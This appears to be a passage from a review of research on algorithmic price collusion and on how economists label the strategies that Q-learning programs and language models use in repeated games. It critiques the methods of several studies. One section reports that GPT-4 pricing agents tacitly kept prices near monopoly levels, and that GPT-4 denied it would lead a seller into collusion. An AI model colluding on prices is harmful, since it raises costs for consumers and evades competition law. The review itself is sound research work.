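If an algorithm cuts its price to punish undercutting, a rival's price increase should not provoke the same response. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price increases also led to aggressive price wars. Some programs even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalized departures from them.

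In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version of that study. They argued that the behaviour is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes higher prices, but acknowledged that it is puzzling for programs to learn this by trial and error. They are right about incentives, since a price cut can be unprofitable whether or not a price increase is too. But the study's result changes what the label predicts, because these programs seem to punish any departure from the usual prices, which can keep prices low as well as high.

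According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, firms that started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%. The makers of these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a firm's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. A test that only forced price cuts would not show how these strategies work.

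### High prices from poor learning

Programs that cannot punish sometimes charge high prices. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), Dolgopolov proved that Q-learning programs without memory can settle on mutual cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. In Hansen, Misra and Pai's *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), sellers' programs ran price experiments while ignoring their competitors' prices. If the experiments gave a clear enough signal, prices could still rise as high as the monopoly level.

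In a 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of high prices. They simulated two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Some programs explored at random, while others explored only because their starting values were too optimistic, which made each untried price look attractive until poor results lowered its value.

Without memory, the programs that explored at random nearly always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic ones settled well above that. The same difference appeared when the programs had memory but little patience, meaning they gave almost no weight to future profit. When programs that explored at random had both memory and patience, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits, and the forced-cut test detected punishment. It detected none in the optimistic programs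 that lacked memory or patience. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish the two cases, at least in a simple market.

*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) instead attributes seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration, and argues that more sophisticated programs might compete more. The evidence on exploration is mixed. In the 2020 experiment, profits tended to be highest when programs explored extensively and learned slowly. In the prisoner's dilemma, more exploration raised cooperation in some treatments and lowered it in others. A fall in prices after more exploration suggests that the earlier prices were a mistake, but it could also mean that exploration disrupted a working collusive scheme.

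Lambin went further in a 2024 conference paper, arguing that the apparent punishments are a by-product of both programs learning at the same time. This could explain price wars between programs that are still learning, but it is harder to apply to the 2020 test, because the policies were frozen and any response to the price cut was already in the tables.

Both sources can occur in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learning programs that trade in simulated financial markets. They traced the programs' unusually high profits partly to punishment-like strategies triggered by price movements and partly to learning errors the programs shared.

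Even genuine collusion might matter little if programs take too long to learn it. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95, all rounds after the first 165 together contribute less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted profit. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that speed was an open issue and suggested that firms might train their programs in simulations before using them.

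### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play nearly the same pricing game for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and wrote plans for its next turn. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

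The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version, and the average price was 1.79.

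To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then went back to early rounds of the finished games, erased the agent's notes, and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original game. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot explain these opposite effects, so the text in the plans influences the price.

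This is evidence about what makes an agent keep its price high, but not about whether its rival would punish a cut. To study punishment, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on its own and its rival's price in the previous round. With the first version of the instructions, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its rival had cut, and carried over about half of any change in its own price to the next round. With the second version, it lowered its price by only 0.02 for each 1.00 that its rival had cut. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

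But the estimated response seems too weak to deter a cut. Suppose both agents charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round. It gains about 0.028 under the demand formula. A rival that follows the estimates for the first version lowers its price by one cent in the next round, half a cent in the round after, and so on. This costs the agent that made the cut only about 0.011 in total, so the cut is profitable. The estimates describe average behaviour in ordinary play, but a sudden cut might provoke a much stronger response. Forcing a cut at a saved point in the game would test this.

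Another experiment by Fish and colleagues casts doubt on the punishment explanation. In economic theory, threats work less well on impatient sellers, and the Q-learning programs did charge less when the discount factor was low. But when GPT-4 agents were told that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, their average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. These agents mentioned price wars more often than agents with otherwise similar instructions. The models may not have acted on the instruction, or their high prices may not depend on weighing future losses against present gains.

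Language models can also avoid competing without coordinating on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices. Without communicating directly, the firms divided the market by specializing in different products. The equivalent of a forced price cut would be to make one firm start selling the other's product.

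### What a regulator could test

Calvano and colleagues proposed in 2020 that authorities who suspect collusion could subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. Authorities can't test human managers this way, because nobody can know how they would have responded to price cuts that never happened. Such tests could reduce the risk of punishing innocent firms, and might justify a stricter policy towards collusion without an agreement. In a second article that year, *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, they and the economist Joseph Harrington called on computer scientists, economists and lawyers to work out how to change policy on collusive pricing learned by algorithms.

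Such a test could understate collusion if a regulator ran one firm's program against a stand-in. In their experiments, pairing trained programs with new partners cut the profit gain from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with its original partner. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not fully. A regulator would therefore do better to test the two firms' actual programs together.

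A simpler proposal is to check whether a program uses competitors' prices as an input, but this would miss Courthoud's self-punishing programs, which keep prices high without that input. Another option is for regulators to intervene while the programs are still learning, which Abada and Lambin (2020) found might prevent seemingly collusive outcomes in simulations of battery operators.

Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," meaning that firms cannot blame their software. But a firm that wants to comply may struggle to find out what its model would do. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

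Looking for punishments may also miss some of the ways high prices arise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, argues that prices can be high even if neither seller's strategy contains a threat. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), proposes an audit that avoids this problem because it does not need to identify a strategy. The audit tests whether a seller could have earned more by consistently charging something else, given the prices its competitors charged.

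In the game with 15 prices, a seller that charges 1.78 against a rival at the same price earns 0.322 a round, but it would have earned 0.353 at 1.58. If this continues for long, the seller fails the audit. A seller charging the competitive price of 1.47 against a rival at the same price passes, because no other price would have earned more. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a colluding seller cannot defend its high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war.

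A seller whose program has merely learned badly would fail the audit too, but could pass by switching to a program that responds better to the market. The audit requires an estimate of how much the seller would have sold at other prices. A program that has charged 1.78 for months provides almost no data on this, so sellers would have to vary their prices occasionally to show that they are not colluding.

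## Language models sorted into four textbook strategies

A language model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma by reading the rules and past moves as text and replying with its next move. Unlike a Q-learning program, it has no table of responses that a researcher could use to check a label. The first researchers to classify language models had only the moves to analyze, and they borrowed SFEM from the experiments with people.

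In the 2024 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The copies cooperated in 75 to 80% of rounds regardless of the reward and the discount factor, so they cooperated significantly more than people did when the incentives to cooperate were weak. SFEM mainly assigned them Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Those four strategies differ only after a defection, so the split among them must depend on the rounds that followed one.

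Fontana and colleagues made defections common by using opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Each of their three models played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. For every game, they used SFEM to give each candidate strategy a similarity score between 0 and 1, then averaged the scores. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 most resembled grim trigger against opponents that cooperated less than about 60% of the time, and Always Cooperate against more cooperative ones. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger throughout.

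These labels are less informative than they look. An opponent that cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average. Grim trigger then defects for the other 98 rounds, so it differs from Always Defect in about two moves out of a hundred. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds against opponents that mostly defected, so grim trigger, its best-scoring strategy, must have mispredicted roughly that share of its moves.

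The amount of history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt listed the whole game, it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50.

### Training a classifier on synthetic play

SFEM calculates from a formula how likely each strategy is to have produced a set of moves. A supervised classifier instead learns from examples that already have the correct label. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, built one in these steps:

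1. They generated games played by simple programs that follow Always Cooperate, Always Defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, so that the right answer was known.
2. They added noise to some of the games by reversing each move with a probability of 5%.
3. They wrote each round as a pair: what both players did in the previous round, and what the player did next.
4. They trained several kinds of classifier on these sequences. The best was a recurrent network, which reads the rounds in order and carries a summary forward from one to the next. It labelled about 94% of the noisy games correctly.
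5. They fed it games played by language models. For each player, the network returns four probabilities that add up to 100%.
6. They kept only the games in which the top probability was above 0.9 for both players.

The language models played ten-round games in FAIRGAME, a software framework for running such experiments. Llama 3.1 405B's play was classified as win-stay-lose-shift in 46.5% of the games that passed the filter, the largest share of any strategy for any model. Win-stay-lose-shift was also GPT-4o's most common strategy (34.1%), followed by Always Cooperate (26.4%), while Always Defect made up only 10.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Always Cooperate in 31.7% of its games and win-stay-lose-shift in 29.6%. Mistral Large had the most even spread, with 29.9% tit-for-tat, 26.1% Always Cooperate, 24.3% win-stay-lose-shift and 19.7% Always Defect.

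The shares depend heavily on how games that fit more than one strategy are counted. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well, and Huynh and colleagues counted such a game once for each. Suppose a model and its partner cooperate throughout 50 games, and the model always defects in another 50. The first 50 games yield 150 labels and the others yield 50, so each of the four strategies gets a 25% share. The model's shares would look balanced, much like Mistral Large's, even though it behaved in only two ways.

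The paper is also inconsistent about its results. Its conclusion says that Llama often defaults to Always Defect, although nearly half of Llama's labels are win-stay-lose-shift. The main text reports that Always Defect was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. An appendix reports that it was most common in English, and that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the languages carry cultural values into the models' play, but the language pattern is weak support for this because it reverses between the two analyses.

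### What a confidence threshold removes

Huynh and colleagues argue that a probability above 0.9 shows close agreement with a textbook strategy, and that the filter screens out "transitional states, mixed strategies, or inconsistent play patterns." But those are the games in which a language model is most likely to be doing something not on the list. The paper leaves them for later study and does not report how many there were, so Llama's 46.5% could apply to most of its games or only a small part of them.

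The filter also lets through many games that none of the four strategies explains. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, so each one measures how well a strategy fits compared with the other three. For an ideal classifier that assumes a 5% error rate and equal starting odds, each additional mismatch makes a strategy 19 times less likely. If the best strategy mispredicts three of ten moves, the next best mispredicts four and the others do much worse, the classifier gives the best one a probability of 95%. Yet a program that followed that strategy with a 5% error rate would make three or more errors in only about 1% of such games.

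By a rough calculation, if both players tossed a coin for every move, this classifier would still assign about two thirds of them a strategy with more than 90% confidence. One of the four strategies usually fits a random sequence slightly better than the rest, and matching one more move than the next best strategy is normally enough to reach that confidence.

A perfect fit is no guarantee either. Suppose that a grim-trigger player meets an opponent who defects once, in round 3:

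| | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C C D C C C C C C C | |
| **Grim-trigger player** | C C C D D D D D D D | |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C C D D D D D D D | 10 |
| Always Defect | D D D D D D D D D D | 7 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C C C C C | 4 |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C C C C C C | 3 |

The ideal classifier would label this player win-stay-lose-shift with a probability above 99.9%. The label is wrong, but this game could not reveal the error because win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger differ only after mutual defection. Grim trigger is not among the four classes, although Fontana and colleagues found it most often in two earlier Llama models. Some of Llama 3.1's win-stay-lose-shift labels could therefore be misclassified grim trigger.

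### Games that fit one rule, several or none

The same 16 researchers used the classifier much more cautiously in their next study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026; accepted by the Royal Society's journal *Interface Focus*). They dropped the confidence threshold and first checked whether any of the four strategies fitted exactly.

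Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each played against a copy of itself. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and instructs the model to keep its total penalty low over ten rounds. It labels the two actions only as Option B and Option A. The table gives the penalties in one round, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates (B) | Other defects (A) |
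|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates (B)** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player defects (A)** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, in all four combinations, and ran each setup ten times. This produced 10,000 games, or 20,000 agent-games, each made up of one player's ten moves in a game.

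For each agent-game, a simple program compares every move with what each of the four strategies would have prescribed. The moves may match exactly one strategy, several, or none. The recurrent network labels only the last two cases, choosing from the matching strategies if there are several and from all four if there are none.

The next table shows how each label was assigned. It includes a sixth model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that the researchers reported separately. Adding this model brings the total to 24,000 agent-games.

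| Label | Agent-games | One strategy fits (%) | Several fit (%) | None fits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6 | 36.9 | 39.6 |
| Always Defect | 7,439 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 97.1 |

About 60% of all agent-games match none of the four strategies. Tit-for-tat was the only exact match in about 120 agent-games and win-stay-lose-shift in about 70, together less than 1% of the total. Nearly all the other agent-games given those two labels match none of the four strategies, but the network had to assign each one a label.

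The models may still be playing tit-for-tat in some of the games labelled Always Cooperate. Two copies of a perfect tit-for-tat player would cooperate for all ten rounds, which also fits Always Cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift. The table contains about 4,200 agent-games that fit several strategies, and the network labelled all but about 18 of them Always Cooperate, although the moves fit the other matching strategies equally well. If it had picked tit-for-tat in those games, tit-for-tat labels would have almost tripled, from 2,277 to about 6,450. The earlier study counted such games under all three strategies, which may be one reason why it found so much more win-stay-lose-shift.

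The evidence for unconditional play is better. In about 2,700 agent-games, a model cooperated in every round even though its partner had defected at least once before the last round. In about another 2,650, the model defected in every round. The label accurately summarizes what the model did in those games.

### How well the four strategies fit each model

The models differ widely in how often exactly one strategy fits. The next table separates the two smallest multipliers, where no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1, from the other eight. The last column shows how many of the ten moves deviate from the closest strategy, averaged over all multipliers.

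| | One strategy fits, multiplier up to 0.1 (%) | One strategy fits, multiplier 0.25 or more (%) | Moves that break the closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9.8 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32.2 | 15.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1 | 53.6 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.6 | 17.1 | 0.7 |

Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow textbook strategies less closely as the penalties grow. The number of moves that break the closest strategy also rises for Claude, Gemini and Qwen, which supports this conclusion. For Grok, it falls from 0.92 at the smallest multiplier to 0.37 at the largest. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large. Ten defections in a row fit only Always Defect, while ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three strategies, so a model can drop out of the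 "one strategy fits" column just by cooperating more.

Claude and GPT depart from the textbook strategy that fits them best in two moves out of ten. By a rough calculation, a player who tossed a coin would do so in a little over three. Han and colleagues call the labels for these two models the weakest evidence in their paper.

Play that matches none of the four strategies can still follow a simple, sensible rule. For example, because the prompt specifies ten rounds, a model might cooperate for nine and defect in the last, when its partner can no longer respond.

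Han and colleagues also measured how much more often a model cooperated after its own cooperation than after its own defection, and made the same comparison for its partner's last action. The model's own last action made the larger difference in all five models. For Claude the two differences were close, at 29 percentage points for its own action and 24 for its partner's. For Qwen they were 75 and minus 10, meaning that Qwen cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. A tit-for-tat player would score 0 and 100.

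These figures may exaggerate how much a model's next move depends on its own last one, because they pool many games. If a model always cooperates in half its games and always defects in the other half, it cooperates 100% of the time after its own cooperation and 0% of the time after its own defection. The difference is 100 points, although the model doesn't respond to anything within any single game. This matters most for Qwen, which made the same move in every round in 60% of its games.

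### What 98.5% accuracy measures

Han and colleagues trained their network on about 258,000 synthetic games and tested it on another 64,512, of which it labelled 98.5% correctly. At error rates not included in the training data, accuracy fell to 93.6% when 10% of moves were errors and to 81.1% when 20% were. Claude and GPT depart from the closest strategy on slightly more than 20% of their moves.

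All of these test games came from programs that followed one of the four strategies. The score therefore measures only how well the network can tell the four apart when one of them is correct. The test included no players that used another rule, and the network has no "none of these" label. A network could therefore score 100% and still give a meaningless label to every game that a language model plays.

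The test may overstate accuracy even for a language model that uses one of the four strategies. In the synthetic games, the opponents moved at random, so they defected often enough to expose the differences between strategies. In the experiment, each language model played a copy of itself. If a model played perfect tit-for-tat, both copies would cooperate throughout, and the network would almost certainly mislabel them as Always Cooperate every time, even though it recognized 97.4% of the tit-for-tat players in the test.

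The synthetic errors are also likely to be simpler than a language model's deviations from a strategy. The training programs make errors with the same probability in every round and every state. A model that deviates from tit-for-tat only in the last round, or only after a long run of defections, is following a different rule, which random errors imitate poorly.

### Multiplying every payoff

In game theory, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves a game strategically unchanged, like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. For example, the condition for grim trigger to sustain cooperation depends on the ratio of two payoff differences, so the multiplier cancels out. A player who cares only about the payoffs should therefore make the same choices at every scale.

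All five models violated this prediction. Grok changed the most, cooperating in 27% of rounds at the smallest multiplier and 91% when the multiplier was 2. GPT ranged from 44% to 68%, Gemini from 68% to 87%, Qwen from 40% to 49% and Claude from 37% to 45%. When Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the multipliers among the games, differences this large almost never occurred.

The strategy labels changed too. The table shows each label's share at the smallest and the largest multiplier, as percentages:

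| | Always Cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.0 → 14.0 | 20.5 → 22.2 | 8.8 → 19.0 | 43.8 → 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 29.8 → 50.7 | 11.8 → 17.8 | 12.5 → 14.0 | 46.0 → 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.8 → 51.5 | 6.8 → 14.2 | 6.2 → 15.2 | 13.2 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.0 → 33.8 | 0.5 → 4.8 | 9.0 → 10.0 | 48.5 → 51.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.0 → 79.0 | 5.8 → 4.2 | 9.8 → 8.0 | 66.5 → 8.8 |

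Grok would look like a defector if tested only with tiny penalties and like a cooperator if tested only with huge ones. Claude's cooperation rate was almost the same at both extremes (41% and 40%), but its Always Cooperate share fell by half and its win-stay-lose-shift share doubled. Claude was one of the two models that fit the four strategies worst, so this change may reflect the classifier more than Claude's behavior. Grok and GPT shifted mostly between always cooperating and always defecting, which their raw cooperation rates confirm.

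Grok's rate of cooperation rose and fell as the penalties grew. It cooperated in 82% of rounds at a multiplier of 0.25, 63% at 0.5, 81% at 1, 88% at 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. One would expect a steady change if it were responding to higher stakes, so this pattern suggests that it was reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt. Some of the reaction came before any play, since Grok's rate of cooperation in the opening round varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales.

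Han and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Models may process decimals such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea with Gemini by writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, which changed cooperation by only about one percentage point. Another possibility is that the interrogation story and the line about being cooperative or selfish stay the same when the penalties are scaled, so their weight relative to the numbers may change. The theoretical prediction also assumes that a player cares only about the penalties, so a model that gives weight to the story could respond to the scale without misunderstanding the game.

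### What "cooperate" means to the model

A strategy label can describe a model's moves accurately and still be misleading about the model. Qwen cooperated in only 7% of rounds when its prompt described it as cooperative, and in 80% when its prompt described it as selfish. Its nearly even split between Always Cooperate and Always Defect therefore mostly reflects these two descriptions, with their effects reversed.

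Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous. A "cooperative" suspect might stay loyal to the partner in crime or might help the interrogators, and the second reading leads to Option A, which the researchers count as defection. Qwen was following its instructions if it read the story the second way. Grok also cooperated less at every multiplier when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini did so only at the two smallest multipliers and cooperated more at the other eight.

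Another problem is that the Arabic and Chinese prompts list the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues kept this wording to reproduce the original FAIRGAME prompts exactly, and they do not attribute differences between languages to language alone. The earlier study also used FAIRGAME, so the mismatch might explain why it found so much defection in Arabic. It would not explain why the models were relatively cooperative in Chinese, where the prompts had the same mismatch.

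Fontana and colleagues had tried to rule out such misunderstandings before classifying strategies. During play, they asked their models about the rules, the history and the current score, and they revised the prompt until the models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time. Neither classifier study reports such a check.

### Resemblance instead of identity

Han and colleagues caution that a label shows only which of the four strategies a ten-round record most resembles: "It is not an identification of the strategy a model is running." They recommend longer games, more candidate strategies, and methods that allow for mixtures. Huynh and colleagues had also planned games of more than 100 rounds, noting that experiments with people suggest players are still learning during the first 25. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the 2026 study cost less than $160 in total.

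Longer games would help with models such as Claude, whose play varies from round to round. When two copies of a model have settled into mutual cooperation, a researcher would have to introduce a defection, either by replacing one copy with a scripted opponent or by forcing it to deviate, as Kasberger and colleagues did with their Q-learning programs.

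## Language models described by response profiles and by their own words

A response profile describes a model's behaviour in more detail than a strategy name, which gives only the closest rule on a list. The profile consists of the percentages of the time that a player cooperates after CC, CD, DC and DD (with the player's own action first, as before). Tit-for-tat's profile is 100, 0, 100, 0, and Always Cooperate's is 100 in every state.

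Suppose a model always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates after 30% of its opponent's defections. Its profile is 100, 30, 100, 30, which lies between the two strategies but closer to tit-for-tat. A model that cooperates after 40% of defections would get the same name. The table shows an opponent's average payoff per round against each in a long game, if mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The last column shows the average time two such players take to return to mutual cooperation after one of them defects by mistake.

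| Defections forgiven | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent alternates C and D | Opponent always defects | Rounds to recover from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | never |
| 30% | 3 | 2.95 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 100% (Always Cooperate) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An opponent does best to cooperate with a player that forgives 30% of defections, but can exploit one that forgives 40% by defecting every other round. This exploit pays off when the player forgives more than one third of defections. Someone who knew only the name "tit-for-tat" would miss this difference and would wrongly expect a single mistake to end mutual cooperation for good.

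### Profiles from seven tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which small commercial language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. In the first six, two models faced ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Each type started with two copies, and every copy played every other copy. High-scoring types then gained copies at the expense of low-scoring ones, and this continued for five phases. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The model received a prompt with the payoffs, this probability and up to 20 past moves, and had to give its reasoning followed by C or D.

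The seventh tournament involved three language models, a program that moves at random, and a "Bayesian" program. The Bayesian program works out which of four simple strategies its opponent is most likely using and plays the best reply. The table gives some of the profiles as percentages. The last column shows the strategy obtained by rounding each percentage to 0 or 100.

| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rounded |
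|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% ending | 99 | 16 | 33 | 9 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% ending | 100 | 19 | 56 | 16 | Tit-for-tat |
| GPT-4o mini, seventh tournament (10%) | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% ending | 99 | 3 | 20 | 8 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, seventh tournament (10%) | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 | Grim trigger |
| Claude 3 Haiku, seventh tournament (10%) | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 | No common name |
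| Bayesian program, seventh tournament (10%) | 100 | 4 | 48 | 4 | Grim trigger |

GPT-4o mini's label changes from grim trigger to tit-for-tat because one number in its response profile crosses 50. Gemini and GPT-4o mini have the same label in the seventh tournament, although GPT-4o mini was five times as likely to forgive a defection. The last three numbers in Claude 3 Haiku's profile are all so close to 50 that no label would describe it well.

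The Bayesian program's longer memory also looks like randomizing. According to its description, the program never randomizes, but it cooperated after 48% of its successful defections because its choice depends on the whole match.

GPT-4o mini probably responds to more than the last round too. It forgave 16% of defections when most of its opponents were programmed strategies and 47% in the seventh tournament, although the chance of the match ending was the same in both. A player with a fixed response to each state would have a similar profile against any opponents. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each tournament ran only once.

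Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *The Memory Curse* that older rounds matter. They had copies of open models play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a limited number of past rounds listed in the prompt. In a game about trust, they replaced 78 of the 80 listed rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation and left the two most recent rounds unchanged. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. If the models had responded only to the last round, the invented records would have made no difference.

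A profile also omits the opening move, which can make up most of an agent's play. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, they lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were openings. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out by the third phase, while Gemini cooperated in 2% and ended with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play in this tournament as unconditional cooperation, but it retaliated five of the six times that an opponent exploited it and the match continued.

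### Comparing many models with reference strategies

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and summarized each model's reciprocity in two numbers. They are the percentages of the time that it cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected:

| | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Affonso's description |
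|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |

Affonso likens the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, mainly because the grudge-holders rarely cooperate after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates after a defection either. The two strategies differ only after DC, and these figures combine DC with CC. The boundary between the groups is also inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The figures are better at separating models that reciprocate from models that mostly defect.

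Even so, they pool ten games, including several prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and a game about avoiding a crowded bar. A model could look anti-reciprocal just because it cooperated most in the games where its opponents defected most.

Some of the clearest differences between models depend on the round number, which neither kind of profile records. When told in the prompt that a game would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, when nobody could punish a defection.

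Affonso also placed the models in a space with nine programmed strategies. In principle, this avoids forcing a strategy label on every model, because a model that resembles no reference strategy lies far from all of them. The first split in the resulting tree separated all 25 models from all nine programs. However, Affonso built the space from how often each word occurred in the players' written output and how distinctive it was. A tit-for-tat program has no reasoning to write down, so its distance from Claude Opus 4.6 is a poor measure of the difference between their moves, which were similar.

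The models' positions also predict their moves poorly. Anthropic's six models lie close together because they write alike, but the two smaller ones cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger ones about 70%. Distances would be easier to interpret in a space whose axes are the response probabilities, like the one Heller and Tubul used for human players.

### Reasons written before the move

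Language models can also give reasons for their moves, which a table of responses does not show. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a rationale for each of almost 32,000 moves and had two language models code a tenth of them. The coders recorded whether each rationale addressed how long the match would last and whether it addressed the opponent's likely strategy. They sometimes applied the second category differently, because one required an explicit guess at the opponent's strategy while the other accepted any reference to the opponent's past moves.

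When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini defected on nearly every move, and almost all of its rationales mentioned the short horizon. In one exception, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, so it cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude from such patterns that the written reasoning produces the decision.

The mistake suggests that the written reasoning influences the move, but the patterns are correlations. A short horizon could make a model both defect and write about the horizon, even if the writing had no influence on the move. Testing for that influence would require correcting the calculation in Gemini's text and seeing whether the model then defected.

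Liu and colleagues intervened by having models give a decision without written reasoning. This affected Llama 3.3 70B most in one game. When the model could see 80 past rounds of that game, it cooperated in every round without reasoning but in only 7% of rounds with it. Writing reasons can thus change what a model does, so researchers who ask for explanations may be studying a different policy from the one the model follows when it answers directly.

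The topics in the reasoning text were a weaker guide to the decision. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their texts and still mostly cooperated, while other models mentioned it and stopped cooperating. Liu and colleagues found that models which kept cooperating wrote more about long-term benefits, so they trained Mistral-7B on texts with that emphasis. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from between 17% and 85%, depending on the game, to at least 96% in all four. But 98% of the training texts ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to reason differently.

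### A model that announces tit-for-tat

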